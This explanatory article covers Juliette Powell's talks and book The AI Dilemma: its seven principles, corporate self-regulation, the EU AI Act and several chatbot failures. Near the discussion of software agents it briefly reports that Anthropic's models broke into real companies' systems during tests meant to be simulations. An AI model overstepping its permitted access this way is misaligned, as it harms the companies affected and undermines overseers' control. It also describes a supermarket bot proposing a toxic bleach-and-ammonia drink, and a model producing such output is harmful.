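# Juliette Powell's talks and interviews on The AI Dilemma and generative AI

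## Juliette Powell, her book and the record of her appearances

Juliette Powell is a New York consultant and university teacher who advises companies on developing and using artificial intelligence. She wrote *The AI Dilemma: 7 Principles for Responsible Technology* with her business partner, the writer and editor Art Kleiner. Kirkus Reviews gives its publication date as 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Powell and Kleiner had set out to write about many kinds of automated systems, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, but they promoted the book to audiences who had just discovered generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. Over the next year and a half, Powell discussed both subjects on podcasts, in the business press and at conferences. She argues that companies are responsible for the harm their systems do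 to people, that large companies cannot be relied on to police themselves, and that any company can do a good deal before the law forces it to.

She has described the dilemma of the title in more than one way. A passage of the book that Kirkus quotes places it in people: machines can learn, and the doubt is whether humans can learn to manage them, with real control instead of the illusion of it. Powell (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a set of keynote slides from that fall, has a simpler version, in which the technology is dangerous in the wrong hands and beneficial to all in the right ones. The slides make the trouble depend on who holds the tool. The book's version is less comforting, since well-meaning people can also believe they are in control when they are not, and most of her advice to companies assumes that version. (Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology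 gave a talk with the same title in March 2023. It is a separate work.)

### From broadcasting to Columbia

Powell was a presenter on the Canadian music channels MusiquePlus and MuchMusic when Mitch Joel, who hosts the business podcast Six Pixels of Separation, first knew her in the mid-1990s. She later wrote a book on social networks in business. As a consultant at Intel Labs, she worked on WeTheData, a project about personal data. In 2017 she went back to study at Columbia University. She now runs the consultancy Kleiner Powell International with Kleiner and, according to her *About* page, teaches graduate students in New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program.

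The book grew out of her Columbia research. That work was an undergraduate thesis, as Shaun Sutner of the trade publisher TechTarget reports. The trade magazine SupplyChainBrain gives its title, "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", and says the degree was in sociology. In CXOTalk's *Building Ethical AI* (2024), a long interview for executives, Powell calls the thesis her "dissertation", which could suggest a doctorate.

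Powell says that after years in industry she wanted time to think about what the technology was doing to society. Around 2017, she told CXOTalk, company after company was publishing its own principles for responsible technology, and much of it looked to her like greenwashing because the companies had no real way of putting the principles into practice. She looked for what the codes had in common and tested her hypothesis on engineers she knew in various countries and industries. The common elements became the seven principles, so she accepted the content of the corporate codes while criticizing the lack of means to implement them. The engineers were informed, but because they were people she already knew, they were not a representative sample of the profession.

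The book also supports the list by comparing it with the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in the autumn of 2022. The blueprint's five principles matched ones the authors had already identified, and they placed the government's wording at the head of five chapters. The agreement is reassuring, but it proves little if the officials and the authors had read the same earlier codes, as they probably had. The list's last two principles, which advise companies on how to organise themselves, have no obvious counterpart in the blueprint.

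Sutner reports that the authors went back and revised the text after ChatGPT arrived. They had little time before they previewed the book at New York University on 13 April 2023. *The AI Dilemma, 7 Principles for Responsible Technology Book Preview Event* (2023), NYU's announcement, already put "generative content creators" ahead of self-driving vehicles and predictive analytics. The book's framework predates ChatGPT. Powell prefers to speak of "Triple-A systems", which her slides define as autonomous, adaptive and algorithmic, and her standard cases are systems that make decisions about people: the robotaxi, the automated credit check and the Dutch government's anti-fraud software with its false positives. A chatbot that drafts an email differs from these systems, so Powell is extending her principles when she applies them to it.

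### The seven principles

Powell and Kleiner's *The AI Dilemma* sets out four principles for AI systems and three for the organisations that create them. The headings below follow the book's chapter titles.

1. Be intentional about risk to humans. Designers should work out what harm a system could do to people and make that part of the design from the start.
2. Open the closed box. Any observer, and not just the engineers, should be able to understand how the system works.
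3. Reclaim data rights for people. Individuals should be able to protect and manage their personal data.
4. Confront and question bias. Makers should look for the prejudices built into a system and reduce them.
5. Hold stakeholders accountable. Organisations need procedures that make them answer for the damage their systems cause.
6. Favor loosely coupled systems. An organisation should keep its parts separate enough to contain a failure in one before it spreads to the rest.
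7. Embrace creative friction. Anyone involved in development should be able to raise a problem without fear of reprisal, even if this slows things down.

The authors word their principles differently in interviews. Sutner records the third principle as "people own their own data", a stronger claim than the chapter title makes. An owner can sell data or refuse to hand it over, whereas a right to protect and manage data may fall well short of ownership. Kleiner told Sutner that opening the closed box means looking at the company and the people who built the system as well as the algorithm. Powell told CXOTalk that she cares more about explainability than transparency, with explainability meaning an account of a decision that engineers, regulators and the people affected can each use.

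She also avoids the phrase "ethical AI", which interviewers keep using. She asks "ethics for whom?" because, she says, any ethics comes with a point of view. She prefers "responsible technology", which for her includes responsibility to the billions of people now coming online who don't know that algorithms shape what they see. Her question still applies to the new term, because someone has to decide what a company is responsible for, and none of the seven principles, as worded, specifies how much risk is too much.

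### The four logics of power

Powell answers the question of who should have a say with four viewpoints, which she calls logics of power. *Four Logics of Power*, a chapter posted by the book's publisher, Berrett-Koehler, describes them before any of the principles. It begins with the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, who called for a worldwide discussion of its use on embryos and did not want scientists to decide alone. Powell and Kleiner want an equally broad discussion of AI. They admit that no international agreement has completely halted a technology, but think such talks have made several less dangerous.

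People who follow engineering logic value efficiency and hard technical problems. The engineers the authors interviewed put the customer first, by which they meant the company that buys or licenses the system. The interesting problem came second, and the people who would live with the product came third, if the engineers thought about them at all. Responsibility for end users falls to other departments, such as design, legal and public relations.

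Corporate logic puts growth and shareholder value first. Casey Cerretani, an engineer and executive who has worked at several large technology companies, told the authors that firms growing at 70 percent a year do not go back to do "housekeeping", meaning to address harm to vulnerable people. The chapter adds that the specialists who prepare slides for senior managers may include only what they think the sponsors want to hear, so warnings are weakened before they reach those managers.

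Social justice logic puts people above profit, efficiency and security, and its adherents work through petitions, walkouts, leaks and whistleblowing. Its central demand comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who wants the companies that profit from an algorithm to prove that it is harmless, whereas the public now has to prove that it does harm. Government logic is about protecting a territory and serving its citizens. Governments have mixed motives because they both regulate and use AI, and because politicians can be both targets and customers of automated manipulation. Powell is blunter in her slides than in the book, saying that government values technology as a way to "track" people as well as to serve and protect them.

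The chapter says that no logic is right or wrong in itself, but it calls corporate logic "inherently narrow" and says nothing as harsh about the other three. The evidence is also thinner than the scheme suggests, since Cerretani is quoted or cited under all four headings, and some of the engineers the authors met turned out to be motivated mainly by social justice. The scheme is a loose description of how four groups of people think. It works better as a checklist for a meeting, to make sure somebody has asked how a system looks to the regulator or to the person it turns down.

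The book uses the exercise to judge a system better. Powell told CXOTalk that it could also help persuade people, by finding out what matters to them and what they would give up. She said that Silicon Valley and government had collaborated a good deal, but that corporations and social justice groups had not, because they are so often at odds.

### What she said, where and to whom

The first coverage came from trade journalists. On 23 August 2023 CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, quoted an email from Powell and Kleiner about the software company Salesforce, which had just forbidden customers to use its AI for purposes including deepfakes, child abuse and automated decisions with legal effects. They wrote that the policy might look unenforceable, but violators could lose their licences. In September SupplyChainBrain went through all seven of the book's principles, mostly in Kleiner's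 words. Juliette Powell's *In The Media* page lists other items from those weeks, including a piece of career advice and an article about a chatbot that suggested roast potatoes with mosquito repellent. Metacast's *Juliette Powell* (2023) lists a 44-minute interview on the podcast Leadership Today, dated 17 October.

SUCCESS magazine's profile *A Day in the Life of AI Consultant Juliette Powell* (2024) appeared online on 8 January. The profile reports that someone introduced her at a keynote as "the female Elon Musk", and that when the next host asked ChatGPT for help with an introduction, it repeated the phrase as fact. The CXOTalk interview came out on 1 March. Her hour-long conversation with Joel on Six Pixels of Separation followed on 5 May. According to his notes, it ranged from data ownership to the Apex benchmark, her model of how competition pushes companies towards low responsibility.

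Several other podcast appearances are harder to date. Powell and Kleiner appeared together on TechTarget's Targeting AI, on AI and the Future of Work, and on Redefining AI, which the software vendor Squirro produces. Powell was also a guest on Transforming Work with Sophie Wade.

In February 2025 Powell sat on a panel for the insurer Intact Financial, and the investment firm Hannah Grey published an interview with her, "Beyond the Illusion of Control", in its annual journal. No later interview has turned up, and in August 2026 her home page still presented the Hannah Grey piece as her latest. So when she talks about chatbots, she mostly means ChatGPT in its first two years, along with Google's Bard and the early Gemini models that replaced it.

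The CXOTalk transcript is the best source for Powell's own words at length, but it is machine-generated and seems uncorrected. "Gen AI" appears as "DNA", and the four logics as "false objects". Many of the other conversations survive as recordings with a summary by the host, which lists the topics discussed but not what she said about them.

She was also speaking off the cuff, and she made mistakes. She told CXOTalk that the French company Mistral had just "been bought", but Microsoft had only taken a small stake. She said that Doudna declined to release CRISPR until the world had talked it over, whereas the book says, more accurately, that Doudna and other scientists called for a pause in research. Where the book and an interview disagree, the book is usually the more reliable guide to what she thinks.

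Juliette Powell has spoken mostly to people who run or finance companies. Her *Speaking* page lists the New York Bankers Association and an event for accounting and finance professionals among past engagements, though it also includes a TEDx talk on unconscious bias. Stern Strategy Group, the agency that represents her, sells her keynotes, workshops and advisory sessions under titles that draw on the vocabulary of *The AI Dilemma*. One is "Mastering the Calculus of Intentional Risk", after her term for deliberately weighing an AI system's benefits against its risks to people.

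That gives her a reason to tell executives that responsibility is good for business and that they need help with it. But she also told CXOTalk that a small shop may not need generative AI at all. The larger problem is that some of her evidence comes from clients and cannot be checked. She said that every company that had consulted her firm in the past year analyzed technology risk separately from business risk, but she named none of them. She could say very little about another major company because she had signed a lifetime non-disclosure agreement.

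## Why she says AI companies cannot regulate themselves

In the CXOTalk interview, Powell explains why companies did so little with the AI principles they published around 2017. A start-up's founders can still hold on to a moral compass, but they then have to please investors, and later perhaps the stock market, while staying ahead of competitors. These pressures force compromises that the founders didn't face at the beginning, and the firm has made many of them by the time it becomes one of the "tech titans". Powell says that companies are in business to make money for shareholders and that how a founder raises money determines much of what follows. She does not attribute the compromises to unusual greed. She concludes that big technology companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves and will continue at full speed until the law steps in.

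Her model of this process, the Apex benchmark, covers both competition between companies and dealings inside them. In her account, a firm that holds a product back for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and inside the firm, directors want to know why it isn't using AI yet. The model does not require anyone to intend harm, which makes it more believable than one that does, but also harder to test, because an observer can attribute almost any corporate decision to pressure afterwards.

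Better evidence would be a company that knew about a harm and chose to do nothing. Kleiner gave an example on the podcast Imaginize World, a few months after the book came out. Someone in Powell's network wrote programs to search social media that could detect hate speech and predatory behaviour towards minors. The programmer asked whether the client wanted this tracked. The client said no, because knowing would make it legally liable, and asked for a system that would keep it from finding out. The story is anonymous and second-hand. It is also evidence against badly written law as much as against companies, since the client was avoiding a rule that made it liable for what it knew.

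Kleiner is less absolute than Powell. He says her thesis's short answer was that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and its long answer was that in some ways they have to. He has worked for companies with lofty ideals, and in his experience the desire of the people at the core to get richer is stronger than those ideals.

### ChatGPT and Bard

Powell's main example is the contrast between the launches of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had about 100 million users within two months. Most people had never heard of the company, so in her view it had little reputation to lose and much to gain by being first. Google had owned similar technology for years, but billions of people already used and trusted its products, and a bad chatbot could put that at risk. Google released Bard in February 2023, "flubbed" the launch, and tried again a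 few weeks later, when the public already had ChatGPT. Powell still calls Google's approach much more responsible because it gave people access in stages, beginning with developers.

Powell's outline is right, though the stages did not come in quite the order she gives. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and gave it to selected testers. An advertisement then showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. The public in the United States and Britain could join a waiting list from 21 March.

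Her praise for Google is harder to accept. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee who had tried Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that the manager in charge of AI governance had overruled her own team's finding that it was not ready. If that is right, Google was careful until a rival frightened it, which would be a stronger case for the Apex benchmark than the one Powell makes. It would also conflict with her account of growth, in which the biggest companies have compromised most. Google hesitated longer than the newcomer, apparently because it had more of a reputation to lose, and that can restrain a large company at least for a while.

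Powell makes a similar point about Gemini, the name Google gave Bard in February 2024. She says that Google "pulled back" on it because it was hallucinating, and that the company took responsibility even though it lost users and investors by doing so. Google kept the chatbot running and paused only its generation of images of people. It had tuned the system to show people of varied backgrounds, and the system did so even when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, which is not a hallucination in the usual sense of a made-up fact. Google acted after those pictures had spread across the internet. Powell's book is mostly about harms like an automated system wrongly refusing someone a loan, where the person has no such picture to post.

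Powell had expected better of OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled, and was surprised by its "shenanigans" at the end of 2023. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also saw the episode as a sign of the shortcomings of self-regulation. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it, so it is unclear whether investors reversed a safety decision. Even so, the board had the formal power to put the company's mission before money, and it could not enforce its decision to dismiss him.

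### What she expects from the law

When the CXOTalk host, Michael Krigsman, asked Powell whether she believed in regulation, she said she believed it was coming: "I'm a realist." That was a careful reply for an audience of executives. Sutner reports that she and Kleiner favour regulation to the extent that it fosters responsible use, and her argument that companies cannot regulate themselves leaves few alternatives. She says that European laws are based much more on human rights and American ones on property rights. The contrast is useful but rough, because American civil rights law forbids lenders to discriminate by race whatever software they use, while the EU's AI Act is built largely like a product safety law.

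Her warning about the Act is mostly about money. She told CXOTalk that its fines would be "at least 1%" higher than those under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and would reach six or seven percent of a company's worldwide revenue, plus damages. The top figure is correct. *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), an article in a New York University law journal, quotes the final text, which sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's ceiling is 4 percent, so she understated the gap. But the 7 percent applies only to practices that the Act bans outright. For most other breaches, including breaches of the rules for high-risk systems, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent, and for small firms it is the lower of the two amounts. The 3 percent figure was more useful for the executives listening, few of whom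 would have been planning a banned practice.

Powell's 2023 slides also put some systems in the wrong category. They list chatbots that pretend to be human among the banned uses, whereas the Act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The slides treat self-driving cars as an ordinary high-risk case, but the Act leaves most regulation of these cars to vehicle law.

Powell and Kleiner are also too hopeful about outside inspection. Powell said companies would likely need an external auditor, and Kleiner compared the checks on high-risk systems to the financial audit of a public company. But the EU AI Act, which Powell holds up against self-regulation, still depends on a good deal of it. The makers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those that score people for credit, assess their own compliance, though authorities can investigate and fine them later.

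She urged companies in March 2024 to prepare "now, if not yesterday", but the deadline has since moved. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* for the trade site Auton AI News, reports that an amending regulation gave the makers and users of most listed high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, and others until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

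The amendment is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, it simplifies the obligations of smaller organisations but adds restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. Companies that only buy AI also have reason to pay attention, because a business that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's maker, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

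### Who needs an explanation

Powell asks for explainability because rules of this kind are of little use if nobody can say how a decision was made. Her three audiences need different explanations. Engineers need to know how the system works and which business assumptions went into the code. Regulators and auditors need to be able to tell whether the company broke the law. The people affected need enough information to defend themselves. She imagines facial recognition software mistaking her for a criminal, and asks how her lawyer could argue the case, or a judge rule on it, if only the system's maker can see how it works.

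Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image of a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. Williams needed to know that the police had used the software, how bad the image was and that they had almost no other evidence. His case supports Powell's preference for explainability over transparency, because publishing the algorithm would have helped him very little.

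Powell and Kleiner give different reasons why AI systems are closed boxes. Powell stresses that the systems are proprietary, while Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain that chatbots are closed because they scour masses of unstructured text and images and learn the patterns as they go. A law can force a company to hand over its documents, but it cannot make a neural network reliably explainable. An engineer's honest explanation of a chatbot may therefore be much less detailed than a judge wants.

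There are also many practical steps between an explainable algorithm and a customer service department that will correct a mistake, as Krigsman observed when he asked how far companies had got. Powell said it depended on where you live, then talked about investment. She was more helpful on record-keeping, saying that the tools to document a system as people build it already exist. But she said staff also adjust the data or the model until they get the results they expected, and much of that goes unmeasured.

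### Engineers, bridges and the death in Tempe

Powell wants to hold engineers responsible as well as companies. She said on Sutner's podcast that software engineers should be trained in responsible work and held accountable when people get hurt. Kleiner compares them with the engineer who is responsible for a bridge not collapsing. He told Imaginize World that software engineers have no comparable certification and no equivalent of the doctor's Hippocratic oath, and that their trade accepts releasing code with bugs and finding out in real use what it does. He thinks that is part of the joy of software, until the unintended consequences start to affect people.

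The comparison makes the older profession look a little more strictly licensed than it is. Many American engineers in manufacturing also work without a licence, and a national licensing exam for software engineers closed in 2019 because it had too few candidates. But the difference matters when software controls something heavy, such as a car. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

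Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The criminal blame therefore fell on the person with the least say in the design, which is what Powell complains about. But licensing engineers might not have prevented the death. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and a conscientious engineer could not have fixed either problem alone.

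### Salesforce's rules for its customers

Powell does give companies credit for setting limits. When asked for an example of a company doing well, she chose Salesforce. She and Kleiner had already discussed its 2023 rules for customers with CIO Dive. Speaking from memory, she described the rules as banning images of child abuse and anything else illegal. She was surprised that Salesforce had not banned these from the start, but called the ban a big step in the right direction.

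The rules go much further than that. A later version of the policy (Salesforce, 2025) bars customers from using the company's AI for payday lending decisions, even when a person has the final say, and from using its generative AI for political campaign material aimed at the public. Other automated decisions with legal effects require a human decision-maker, and the person affected must have a right to an explanation. This right is close to what Powell asks for under explainability, and a private contract imposes it in countries where no law does.

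Several of Salesforce's bans, such as those on social scoring and on reading employees' emotions, follow the AI Act's list of forbidden practices almost word for word. The company's motives were mixed from the start. In its 2023 announcement, it mentioned protecting people, but also meeting the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and "opening up opportunities to collaborate in the market". On Imaginize World, Kleiner asked how Salesforce would enforce its list and whether it would really cut off a paying customer. The policy makes any violation a material breach of contract, but neither Powell nor Kleiner has named a customer that lost its licence.

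### The case for voluntary rules

People who trust companies more than Powell does can point out that the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while the bill was under discussion. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks. Hemphill and Longstreet argue along these lines for private rules in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, and doubt that any current AI threatens humanity's existence. Voluntary standards also cross borders more easily than laws. According to Fortune, the British peer Tim Clement-Jones said several companies were already adopting ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But he has also introduced a bill on algorithms in government, and clearly doesn't think standards are enough.

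The other objection is that regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain. Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an investor's interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting, includes the complaint that the Act assumes one level of responsibility for everybody and so favours large firms. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each of certain high-risk systems. That sum is negligible for Google but significant for a start-up with several products. The delay does not lower this cost, which is partly why Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the recent changes more cosmetic than real.

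The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies are the best test of the first objection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one between September 2023 and May 2024, before any American law required it, and the frameworks sometimes had an effect. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. But a month earlier OpenAI had revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back training unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Its chief science officer told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

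Voluntary rules do adapt faster, but companies can loosen them just as fast, for the reason Powell gives. "Cannot" is still too strong, since the companies have kept some difficult promises. They have been least dependable when they risked losing the race by keeping a promise. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes much of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wants both voluntary action by companies and government action that binds all of them.

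American states have begun to combine the two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois has gone further and will require independent audits from 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators, and the Illinois audits partly do this. The complaint about protecting incumbents has little force against the California and New York laws, because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

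These laws are too narrow. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, has noted that when OpenAI asks for regulation, it tends to mean regulation of models above some threshold, which leaves out products already on sale. The new state laws also focus on the most powerful models and on catastrophic risk, and do nothing for someone turned down by an ordinary credit or fraud system. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by such systems in 2024, but its legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

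Even the laws on powerful models may not last. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a plan to override state regulation of AI, which President Trump was promoting by March 2026. If Congress agreed without creating federal duties to replace the state ones, the companies' safety frameworks would be voluntary again throughout the United States.

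## What she tells companies to do with generative AI

Powell wants companies to ask whether a task needs AI before they ask which AI to buy. On CXOTalk, she gave the example of a simple tax return, which needs only a "logic tree", a fixed set of questions in which each answer determines the next step. An accountant can check every branch, and the tree gives the same result each time, while a chatbot may not. Powell would consider AI only for a return so complicated that the software had to detect patterns in it.

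She has the same doubts about a small family shop using generative AI, and mentions the expense, the damage to reputation and the water use. Expense is now a weak objection, since a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Checking the chatbot's answers costs more, and failing to check them may too.

Powell said that every prompt was like dumping a gallon of water into the ground, which is badly wrong for a single question. Google calculated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, so a gallon would cover more than 14,000 prompts. Altman had given a similar figure for ChatGPT two months earlier. Google left out the water that power stations use, and AI companies have an interest in low numbers. But Mistral, which counted more broadly in July 2025, put a page-long answer at 45 millilitres, or about 84 answers to the gallon. An AI agent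 that works for hours may well use a gallon, because it makes many calls to a model, and a large data centre can strain a dry town's water supply.

### Small experiments and routine work

If a task does need AI, Powell would try the AI out in a "skunkworks", a small unit that works apart from the main business. She would test the unit's best products on a larger scale but would not merge them all into one process, which fits the book's principle of loosely coupled systems. Small experiments often don't scale, she said, so "do not bet the bank on this." The separation protects the main business if something fails, but it could also lead the unit to assess its risks alone, a problem she complains of in her clients. The experiment should probably include people from legal and customer service from the start.

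In the main business she would automate "very rote, simple tasks" first. That is cautious advice, though many such tasks resemble the simple tax return and need only ordinary software. Powell's slides support it with a 2023 experiment on consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Those who used GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. The weaker consultants improved by 43 percent. (She gives 14 percent for the stronger ones, but the researchers reported 17.)

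The tasks weren't rote, however. The consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan how to sell it. Her slides also omit the researchers' warning. When the researchers gave other consultants a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4, those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A task the model can do may look much the same to a manager as one it can't, and "rote" is only a rough way to tell them apart.

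Powell knew the tools could do more than routine work. She told CXOTalk about a video from a Finnish AI lab in which several software agents built a game of Snake. Each agent played a different engineer, such as a quality tester, while others reviewed the work and suggested improvements. After five minutes they had a playable multiplayer game with several levels. She thought this could "reinvent software development", but wondered what would happen when agents from different companies began dealing with one another.

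Snake was an easy test because programmers have published many versions of it. Agents now do much harder work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Later incidents also support her worry. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

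Powell also tells companies to check their data. A company may have cleaned its data and know where they came from, she says, and still find that they don't represent the people the system will affect. It may also have the wrong model for its purpose. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found an example in American hospitals in 2019. Software that picked out patients for extra care had plenty of data on Black patients, but it predicted what patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A company that buys a chatbot can seldom inspect the training data, but it can test the chatbot on the kinds of customers it has and compare the answers they get.

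### The calculus of intentional risk

Powell calls the overall assessment the calculus of intentional risk. Her speaking page describes it as a mixture of intuition and detailed assessment, similar to the work of insurance actuaries, but in her slides it is a list of questions, with less mathematics than the name suggests. She tells executives to ask what could happen to the company's reputation, whether they will break any regulations, whether insurance will cover lawsuits, and what they will lose to competitors if they don't use AI. Then she asks what they are "NOT willing to do to make money", a question she also puts to her advisory clients, according to SUCCESS.

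She says the answers should go into the company's general risk assessment, and executives should consider the short, medium and long term. In one of her examples, an Amazon seller advertises with AI-generated pictures that don't match the goods, and makes more money at first but may lose it later. She would judge a system that deals only with other machines quite differently from one used in law enforcement.

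Apart from the question about limits, the slides cover only danger to the company, so an executive who worked from them alone could complete the exercise without thinking about anyone outside it. The book is stricter. In a passage that SupplyChainBrain quotes, Powell and Kleiner say being intentional about risk means reducing harm to people and communities, and not only "when the costs of reducing risk are low".

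An invented example shows how much this can matter. An electricity supplier wants a chatbot to take over 100,000 customer conversations a year, saving $5 on each. Insurance and legal compliance cost $100,000. Some customers are behind on their bills and want a payment plan, and the chatbot's mistakes lead the company to wrongly cut off 300 households. Each wrongful cutoff costs the company $500 in staff time and compensation, and leaves the household another $1,500 out of pocket for spoiled food and lost work. Alternatively, the chatbot could answer ordinary questions and pass the 20,000 conversations about payment plans to staff, who in this example make no such mistakes.

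| Invented figures, per year | Chatbot handles everything | Staff handle payment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Insurance and compliance | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Company's cost of wrongful disconnections | −$150,000 | $0 |
| **Result for the company** | **$250,000** | **$300,000** |
| Households' losses | −$450,000 | $0 |
| **Result with households included** | **−$200,000** | **$300,000** |

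On these figures, the company would choose the safer design out of self-interest. But suppose few customers complain and each disconnection costs the company only $100. The full chatbot then earns it $370,000, more than the safer design, while the households are no better off. Only Powell's question about limits could then stop the project, and only if the managers had already decided not to let software cut off somebody's power.

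Real penalties can be that small. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misled a grieving passenger about fares, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The electricity company might also have missed the problem in a small experiment. At a rate of three wrongful disconnections per thousand conversations, a trial of 200 would more likely than not produce none.

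Her question about insurance is more pressing now than when she first asked it. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a company should read its policy before relying on it.

### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. In one of her experiments, office workers who chose their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted more than $8 on average to sell it, while those assigned a ticket wanted about $2. Powell and Kleiner use the term for people's feeling that they control an automated system when the system is actually steering their choice.

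Powell's everyday example is Amazon's "buy" button. She told CXOTalk that customers feel in control when they press it and that it saves them time, but many have bought things they didn't need or couldn't afford because buying was so easy. Real control would require them to weigh costs and benefits first. She says much the same about drivers who follow a navigation app through a city they know well, and passengers who use one to correct their taxi driver.

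She admits that nobody will do a cost-benefit analysis of every journey. People can also have good reasons to hand over a decision. The app, for example, may have data on a traffic jam that the taxi driver doesn't know about. It matters more whether people would notice a bad instruction and could still refuse it. By that standard the driver has a good deal of control, and so does the Amazon customer, who can usually send the goods back.

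Robotaxi supervisors have less control, although control is their job. Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to watch the cars remotely and help when one gets stuck. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco. Cruise said that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars, so the supervisors could not reliably reach the vehicles they were nominally in charge of.

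In the summer of 2023, the New Zealand supermarket Pak 'n' Save offered customers a "Savey Meal-bot" that turned their leftovers into recipes. Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* reports that the bot attracted attention for an Oreo vegetable stir-fry, and that customers who entered household items other than groceries got recipes for "poison bread sandwiches" and roast potatoes with mosquito repellent. One user, Liam Hehir, asked what to make with only water, bleach and ammonia. According to DailyAI, the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, proposed an "aromatic water mix" and recommended serving it chilled. News reports said the drink would give off chlorine gas, though bleach and ammonia mainly produce chloramine, which is also poisonous.

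Hehir was plainly testing the bot and was in no danger of drinking the result. The supermarket had the illusion of control, assuming that customers would type in food because it had asked for food. TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy* reports that the company was disappointed that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately, and that it promised to keep adjusting the controls. The company also told customers to use their own judgement. A list of permitted ingredients, about as simple as a logic tree, would have prevented the worst recipes.

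### Creative friction

Powell's seventh principle, creative friction, is meant to make people question a product before its release. Somebody at the supermarket might then have asked what would happen if a customer typed in "bleach". Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain that friction "prevents the smoothness from running away from us". Powell looks for it in teams whose members differ in culture, education and neurological make-up as well as race and sex. She advised one technology company to put social scientists, lawyers and behavioural psychologists on its AI teams. Such groups take longer because someone always has another question, and she told SUCCESS that some people get frustrated. But she believes the groups make better decisions, which work for more people.

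Her speaking page says that successful Wall Street teams inspired the idea, and her slides cite David Stark, a Columbia sociologist who had studied how traders with different ways of valuing shares worked side by side. Stark also helped run the best-known experiment on the subject, which Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues reported in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (2014). Participants traded for real money in small stock markets. *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) explains that the researchers randomly assigned them to markets with one ethnic group or a mixture. Prices in the mixed markets were 58 percent closer to the shares' true values. Traders in the uniform markets overpaid more and made more similar errors.

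That is a large effect, but Varma, a finance professor, points out in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles* that the uniform markets contained only the local majority. Without all-minority markets, the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a mixture from the effect of having minority traders present. Varma finds the theory persuasive but is not impressed by the experiment. Apfelbaum's partial answer is that majority traders also priced more accurately in mixed markets.

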